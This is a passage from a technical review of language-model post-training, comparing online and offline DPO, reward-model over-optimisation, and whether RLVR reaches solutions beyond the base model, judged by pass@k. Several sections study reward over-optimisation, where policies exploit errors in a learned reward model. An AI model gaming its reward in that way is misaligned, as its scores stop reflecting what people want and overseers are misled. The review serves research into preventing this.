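| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the SFT model took as many gradient steps as one epoch of offline DPO and beat it by 6.4 and 5.9 points at the two model sizes. With 600 test posts, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 2.9 points, so each lead is only about twice the standard error. The similar result at both sizes makes chance a less likely explanation. The 1.4-point difference between the two online runs at 2.8B is well within sampling error.

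In the March 2025 version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also tested whether online training had merely exploited GPT-4o's preferences. They measured how well the policies predicted the preference data while staying close to the reference policy, and a round of online DPO improved the offline DPO model on this measure too. When they trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data, online DPO kept a lead of roughly 10 to 12 points. This lead is larger than those in the table, which come from a later version, so the size of the gap probably depends on details of the set-up.

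"Online" is used loosely here. Swamy and colleagues drew all the samples in one batch before training. In their semi-online experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues counted a run as offline if its starting model wrote every response. The lead of about 6 points therefore comes from replacing responses that various other models wrote and humans labelled with the SFT model's own responses, scored by a reward model. It can't have come from continual feedback on the learner's latest mistakes, which seemed to matter in the replay experiment.

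### Whether the samples have value of their own

Tang and colleagues concluded that feedback on a model's own samples is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues list this as the first of six hypotheses, but in their appendix they answer it with the information argument and don't test it experimentally. They add that one could in principle compute the best policy from the reward model without drawing any samples. This would require accounting for every possible summary, which is infeasible, so in practice the policy has to learn from samples.

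Two of their other experiments are more informative. In one, they added posts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the number of online training pairs. Win rates rose only from 56.1 to 56.6 for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 for the larger one, so a shortage of samples wasn't limiting the online runs.

In the other experiment, the SFT model wrote both responses in every offline pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. Offline DPO scored 56.8, online DPO from the SFT model scored 58.8, and online DPO from the offline DPO model scored 65.2. Swamy and colleagues stress the 65.2 because it shows that online training still helps when the preference data are narrow. The 58.8 is more relevant to exploration. When both runs trained on the SFT model's own responses, the online lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0, and a 2.0-point lead is within the sampling error. Much of the original lead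 may therefore have come from training on the model's own responses, which an offline dataset can also contain.

GPT-4o was both the labeller and the judge, which probably favoured the offline run, because it learned directly from GPT-4o's labels while the online run learned from a reward model's approximation of them. The further rise to 65.2 is harder to interpret because that run included a second stage of training, and its KL penalty was relative to the offline DPO model, so the policy could move further from the SFT model.

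### Two tasks where the gain nearly vanished

Swamy and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They assume that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. If so, a few preference pairs can be enough to learn a good reward model, and online training only has to choose among the policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, whereas offline DPO has to choose among all policies. They prove that offline training would give the same result if it were restricted to that smaller set, but the only practical way they know to restrict it is to train a reward model first.

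Some of their measurements fit this explanation. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. Separate reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO policies did, with validation likelihoods of 0.593 against 0.526 at 1.4 billion parameters and 0.610 against 0.545 at 2.8 billion.

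If the explanation is right, online training should gain nothing when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways, first by asking for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. A round of online DPO raised the offline DPO model's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.

They then used ROUGE-L as the reward. It measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary that isn't given to the model. To score summaries accurately, a reward model would have to encode the reference for each post, and a model that encoded it could generate it directly. The offline DPO model scored 0.354. A round of online DPO lowered its score to 0.352, while a second epoch of offline DPO instead raised it to 0.358.

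The two-word result fits the exploration hypothesis equally well, because most posts have only a few sensible two-word summaries, which leaves little to discover through online sampling. The low sampling temperature may also be a cause. Swamy and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between any two next words to the tenth power. A word that is normally twice as likely as the runner-up becomes 1,024 times as likely. If this holds for both words in a summary, all 25 samples are identical about 95% of the time, which leaves DPO nothing to learn from. For a 53-token summary, the same calculation gives 27%.

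The ROUGE-L result is better evidence that the reward model matters, since full-length summaries leave as much room for new responses as the main experiment did. New responses apparently help little when the reward model can't rank them. But the offline pairs in this test were already the best and worst of 25 summaries from the SFT model, so the offline run also had an advantage it lacked in the main experiment.

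### Judging without being able to write

Swamy and colleagues argue that a DPO policy judges responses less well because it has to learn something as complex as writing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of this explanation. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy's implied rewards can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$, even if the policy is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy to write a correct response. When $\delta$ equals $\beta$, this factor is about 2.7, so if the reference policy solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, a policy that judges perfectly may solve it fewer than three times in a trillion.

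They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implied rewards of a trained Pythia-1B policy ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the policy never wrote a correct route.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the implied rewards' dependence on exact wording. Raising a policy's implied reward for one response may not raise it for a paraphrase, and may even lower it. They trained both kinds of reward model from six language models on UltraFeedback. The separate reward models were more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but the implied rewards did about as well or better on mathematics and code.

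This suggests another way online training could help without new labels. The reward model extends a human preference to new wordings, and training on the scored samples passes that preference on to the policy. The new responses would then help by spreading existing judgements, even if none of them is a discovery.

In the Hamiltonian task, if all 25 routes an online learner samples are wrong, even a perfect reward model can't give it a correct one to learn from.

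### Which kind of exploration the result counts against

In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, online training led by about 6 points without any new labels, which an exploration bonus needs in order to help. This is evidence that online training does not win only by learning more about what people like. New labels may still add to the gain, as Guo and colleagues' comparison of a live annotator with a fixed reward model suggests.

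The result doesn't rule out exploration in the sense of searching for better responses. Writing 25 summaries for each of about 93,000 posts produces 2.3 million summaries, and picking the best of each 25 is fairly strong selection. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 25 is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean.

However, the search was very local. Suppose a better summary needs a word that is a tenth as likely as the model's first choice. Ordinary sampling would produce this word about once in 11 attempts, but sampling at a temperature of 0.1 would produce it about once in ten billion. The reward model was therefore comparing summaries that were typical of the policy, and the rare responses that XPO and similar methods are designed to find probably contributed very little to the gain.

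### Responses that the reward model overrates

A wider search would be riskier, because the highest-scoring response is often one whose score is too high. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 25 responses then appears to be 2.8 points above average but is actually 1.4 points above. If the responses are less familiar and the error's standard deviation is 2, the apparent advantage rises to 4.4 points while the real one falls to 0.9.

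Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues that measured it as the gap between the optimised reward model's scores and those of a separate reference model. The gap appeared both in reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of several samples. The same danger is why Cen and colleagues argue for pessimism when no new labels will come. Over-optimisation can't fully explain the gain Swamy and colleagues found, because GPT-4o, not the reward model, judged the final models.

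More labels on the starting policy's responses may not keep the reward model suitable as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly. Training makes it as accurate as possible on the starting policy's responses, at the expense of accuracy elsewhere. Once the policy has changed, a different reward model would be better, but ordinary training wouldn't find it even with unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses.

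One remedy is to reweight the old labels. The method periodically retrains the reward model, multiplying each pair's loss by the ratio of the current policy's probability of writing those two responses to the starting policy's. This uses no new labels or samples. On TL;DR and the AlpacaFarm chat task, it performed better than standard reinforcement learning and DPO. The old labels therefore contained useful information that ordinary training had missed, as the information argument allows.

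Reweighting works less well as the policy moves further from the one that generated the data. If both responses in a pair have become 1,000 times as likely, the pair's weight is a million, and a few such pairs can dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest weight. A response that nobody labelled has no weight, so the method can't correct the reward model's score for something entirely new.

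*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes updating the reward model on the policy's new samples, using the reward model's own scores to label them good or bad. By the information argument, this might make the reward model's scores more consistent on new responses, but it can't reveal whether people disagree with them.

### Whether fresh labels correct the reward model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the more demanding remedy of retraining the reward model on new labels. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm prompts, a simulated rater labelled them, and a new reward model and then a new policy were trained. The rater was a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while the reward models trained on its labels had 70 million parameters. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, so the policy could move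 very far from the reference policy.

After one round of labels, the policy's true score (the rater's own score) fell sharply once the KL divergence passed about 200, and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL. Training the reward model on the labels from all four rounds worked best, but that also gave the reward model four times as much data. Training it on only the 1,000 newest labels still prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that labels on later policies' responses are more useful than the same number of labels on the starting policy's responses.

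Fresh labels reduced over-optimisation, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. When Wolf and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores instead of averages, the reward model's scores diverged from the rater's again at high KL in every round. This is to be expected, because each round's labels cover the previous policy's responses, and the new policy then moves beyond them.

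Correcting the reward model also doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already exploited an earlier one. The most reliable approach was to restart from the SFT model in every round. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy. New labels can only compare responses that the policy still produces, so if it has settled on a few overrated ones, the rater has little chance to steer it towards better ones.

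## Tests with checkable answers: does training reach solutions the base model cannot

A program can check a maths answer or run code on test cases with far less room for error than a person or a reward model judging a summary. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a checker in place of an annotator. A response earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. Training usually uses GRPO, the group-based method that Lanchantin and colleagues also used. Because success is clearly defined, researchers can count how often the starting model already succeeds and measure whether training reaches solutions outside that model's practical support.

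### Estimating support with pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems. Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random subset of size $k$ would include a correct answer:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

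Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 500 samples. With $c = 1$, the formula reduces to $k/500$, so the estimate is 0.2% for pass@1, 1.6% for pass@8 and 51.2% for pass@256. A test that samples one answer per problem would almost certainly record a failure. If training raises the success rate to 20%, pass@8 increases to 83%. That is a large practical gain, but the base model could already reach the solution in a few hundred attempts.

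After a single success, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If it is 1 in 500, a fresh set of 256 samples has a 60% chance of containing no successes. Even a problem with no successes in 256 samples could have a true rate as high as 1 in 86. "Unsolved at $k = 256$" therefore means that success is rare, and a larger sample may still contain one.

When $k$ is large, a model can also score well through lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Code is a safer test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of test cases by luck.

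### Base models that catch up with enough samples

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with their starting models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The mathematics models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The largest $k$ was 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others, including AIME 2024.

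The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them, usually when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. The curves can cross because training helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 10.5% to 40%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

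Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 similar ones. MATH500 is an easier benchmark.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
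| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, accuracy had more than doubled with almost no change in pass@256. Most of the drop in pass@256 came later, when the model was improving little on test problems. Reinforce++, one of the five other algorithms tested, finished slightly above the base model at $k = 256$ on all three sets. So the crossing depends on the algorithm and the length of training.

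To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model failed four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not.

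Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution, but they have less evidence for this stronger claim. They found that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's responses, but they checked this on only two problems, with 16 responses from each model. They also found that training on solutions from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. This resembles the preference experiments in which a weak model gained more from other models' responses than from its own.

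Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, likewise found that more questions lost a verified solution than gained one across the models they evaluated. Some smaller replications are too weak to add much. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR lowered Qwen3-14B's pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, but that is a difference of one problem out of 30.

### Evidence that training can go further

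A reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), disputes the measure and counts a success only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this stricter count, DAPO-Qwen-32B beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had counted only the answer and found that the base model overtook the same trained model on AIME 2024. Lucky guesses may therefore explain the base model's lead there, but not the similar results on code, where guessing is much harder.

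Another reply is that most runs are too short or draw too few samples. ProRL, a 2025 method, trains for much longer and periodically resets the reference model, which loosens the KL penalty, as in SELM's loop. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) says ProRL's approach can raise the pass rate with many samples above the base model's on various reasoning tasks.

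*BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. With 16 samples per prompt, more training raised the average mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.02. On code, training with 16 samples per prompt gained 0.74 points, while training with 512 gained 1.48. A solution with a probability of 1 in 500 appears in 3% of groups of 16 and 64% of groups of 512, so larger groups should help if rare solutions matter. But these average scores don't show whether large samples from the base model already contained the new successes.

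*AuXSpec* (2026), in which a 27-billion-parameter model writes checkable specifications for programs, reports the clearest numbers against the view that the starting model sets a fixed limit on what training can reach. With 256 samples per problem, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 96.3% of about 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for its fine-tuned starting model. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and the starting model solved one that the trained model did not. The trained model also did better with eight samples than the starting model did with 256. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might solve some of the 33 with more samples.

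*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sets of results. It tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples. Training made some of them solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the total hid the gains. Training only on problems with no successes in eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

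Counting newly solved problems can exaggerate discovery, because researchers selected those problems for the base model's earlier failures. If the base model's true success rate on each problem is 1 in 500, a second set of 256 samples from the same unchanged model would solve 40% of the problems that the first set missed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) shows the opposite bias. On eight problems chosen because one system had solved them within 16 samples, that system's accuracy was 9.4%, but it fell to 3.6% when the researchers drew 256 samples. The overtraining study analyzes sampling noise, and its finding that pass@256 rose above the base model's on whole benchmarks is less vulnerable to selection bias because nobody chose those problems by their results.

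### When the starting model never succeeds

GRPO cannot learn from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this case with a graph search task that the base model never solved. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for diversity or better credit assignment all failed. Adding easier versions of the task to the training data worked, with no change to the algorithm.

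Partial credit can also get learning started. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks on which the reference model's pass@k was zero. Training failed when the model was rewarded only for passing every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed let the model learn, although for about 450 steps fewer than 1% of its attempts passed them all. After training switched back to the all-tests reward, pass@k rose by nearly 100 percentage points. Dense rewards failed on the graph task, and the results probably differ because partial credit helps only if it leads towards a full solution.

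Without such a path, a larger run may not help. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) trained a model on physics problems in which a familiar formula stops applying. The model failed to learn eight physical mechanisms. For seven of them, none of about 8,500 samples per mechanism earned a reward. This puts the success rate for each of the seven below roughly 1 in 2,800, a much tighter limit than 256 samples can give.

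Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on a puzzle where the right action was sometimes rare. The chance of learning that action depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success, and about 35 such groups gave a 50% chance. With eight attempts per group, reaching 35 would take about 2,200 groups in total at a success rate of 1 in 500, and about 4.4 million at one in a million. The figure of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters and changes with the training settings, so it is only a rough guide for larger models.

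Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes long solutions reachable by improving the individual steps. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 1,250 attempts, so the solution is practically out of reach even though every step is common. Raising the rate per step to 90% lets the model complete the solution about once in eight attempts.

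Reinforcement learning (RL) has a harder time teaching a model to combine skills if the model has never combined them before. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only when the earlier fine-tuning included some two-part examples. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had each skill separately. The paper notes, however, that earlier work found RL could teach composition. *OMEGA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero on most mathematics problems that need a new strategy. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains of up to 42% in pass@128 when tasks were slightly harder than those in pre-training, but none when tasks were already familiar or far too hard.

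As of late 2026, it seems that RLVR can train a model to reach solutions beyond the base model's boundary, but that ordinary RLVR does not usually do so. Among rarely solved problems, many standard runs lose more than they gain. The runs that do expand the boundary seem to depend on easier problems, partial credit or a low but nonzero success rate. None of the results here show ordinary sampling finding an isolated solution that earns no reward until it is complete. For that case, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed must depend on the base model's coverage.

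### Exploration bonuses with a verifier

Tuyls and colleagues added a bonus to GRPO for responses that differ from the rest of their group. Each response gets a feature vector $h_i$, the average of the base model's internal representations over its tokens. After subtracting the group's mean vector, the reward for response $i$ becomes

$$r_i + \beta_b\, h_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

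where $r_i$ is the checker's verdict, $\beta_b$ is the weight of the bonus and $\lambda$ is a small constant. If seven of eight responses are identical and one differs, the unusual response has a novelty score of about 0.88 and the others about 0.02. With the paper's weight of 0.01, correctness still matters far more. But when all eight answers are correct, only the bonus distinguishes them, so training favours the unusual solution instead of leaving the group alone.

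Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, with three runs per method and 256 test samples per question. Standard GRPO scored below the base model at large $k$, while the version with the bonus matched or beat the base model, with slightly lower scores at low $k$. On AIME 2024, 80 samples from this version did as well as 256 from standard GRPO, though the researchers also used those 30 problems to choose checkpoints. Its responses on MATH were also less probable under the base model, which is more direct evidence of novelty than a higher score.

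They gave no bonus when every response in a group was wrong, because giving one made results worse. The method therefore can't direct the search on a problem until the model has solved it at least once. Its benefit probably comes from preserving several ways of solving problems, which may then help on other problems. The same may be true of GEB.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that a loss of variety spreads between problems. As GRPO training concentrated the model on correct answers to questions it had solved, the model also produced fewer distinct answers to questions it hadn't. Over a long run, the trained model solved fewer training questions than the base model did with the same number of samples.

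Their remedy measures novelty by the final answer. A question has an enormous number of possible written solutions, but the base model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. The bonus has nearly the same form as COPO's but counts final answers, so an answer that has appeared $N$ times for a question earns $1/\sqrt{N}$. A variant called UCB-Con subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the signal is positive for answers seen fewer than four times and negative for those seen more than four times. A separate method, Batch, penalises repeated answers within the current group.

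The table averages the paper's results over two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on two datasets. The scores are percentages on four mathematics tests.

| Method | Best checkpoint, pass@1 | Best checkpoint, pass@32 | Final checkpoint, pass@1 | Final checkpoint, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.9 | 55.0 | 29.8 | 48.3 |
| Simple count bonus | 30.7 | 55.2 | 30.1 | 49.4 |
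| UCB-Con | 32.5 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 49.4 |
| Batch | 31.8 | 54.9 | 31.5 | 51.0 |

UCB-Con improved accuracy by about 2 points, but none of the bonuses noticeably changed pass@32 at the best checkpoints. The bonuses had an advantage in pass@32 only at the end of training, when it had fallen somewhat for every method and least for Batch. They slowed the loss of variety, but these tests don't show that they extended what the model could solve in 32 attempts.

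Song, Kempe and Munos also trained Llama on 996 questions that it had failed in all 512 samples. With the bonuses, it solved more of them during training than it did with GRPO, but none of the methods meaningfully improved its performance on the test questions. This may be because rewarding new final answers encourages the model to try one number after another, so it could hit the right answer without learning a method that works on other questions.

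### What carries over to preference training

Neither a verifier nor an annotator can reward a response that the model never produces. But preference labels have an advantage over all-or-nothing rewards because an annotator can prefer the better of two bad responses. If those preferences lead towards good responses, training can make progress before the model has written one, much as it did with partial credit in the programming tasks.

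These measurements are harder to apply to open-ended requests, which have no agreed line between success and failure. Pass@k then needs a judge to draw one, and large samples magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. If 1 in 500 responses is good, and a judge accepts all of those but also 1% of the others, it has a 92% chance of accepting at least one bad response in 256 samples. Only about one in six accepted responses is good, and that share shrinks as the good responses sought through exploration become rarer.

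Training also depends on recognizing rare correct answers. A verifier can confirm one with a single check, but the judge in Xie and colleagues' two-response problem prefers the worse response 38% of the time. Song, Kempe and Munos limit their method to tasks with checkable answers and a manageable number of outcomes. The representation bonus needs no final answer, so it could in principle work for chat. However, Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without a verifier and without letting the model exploit errors in the reward.
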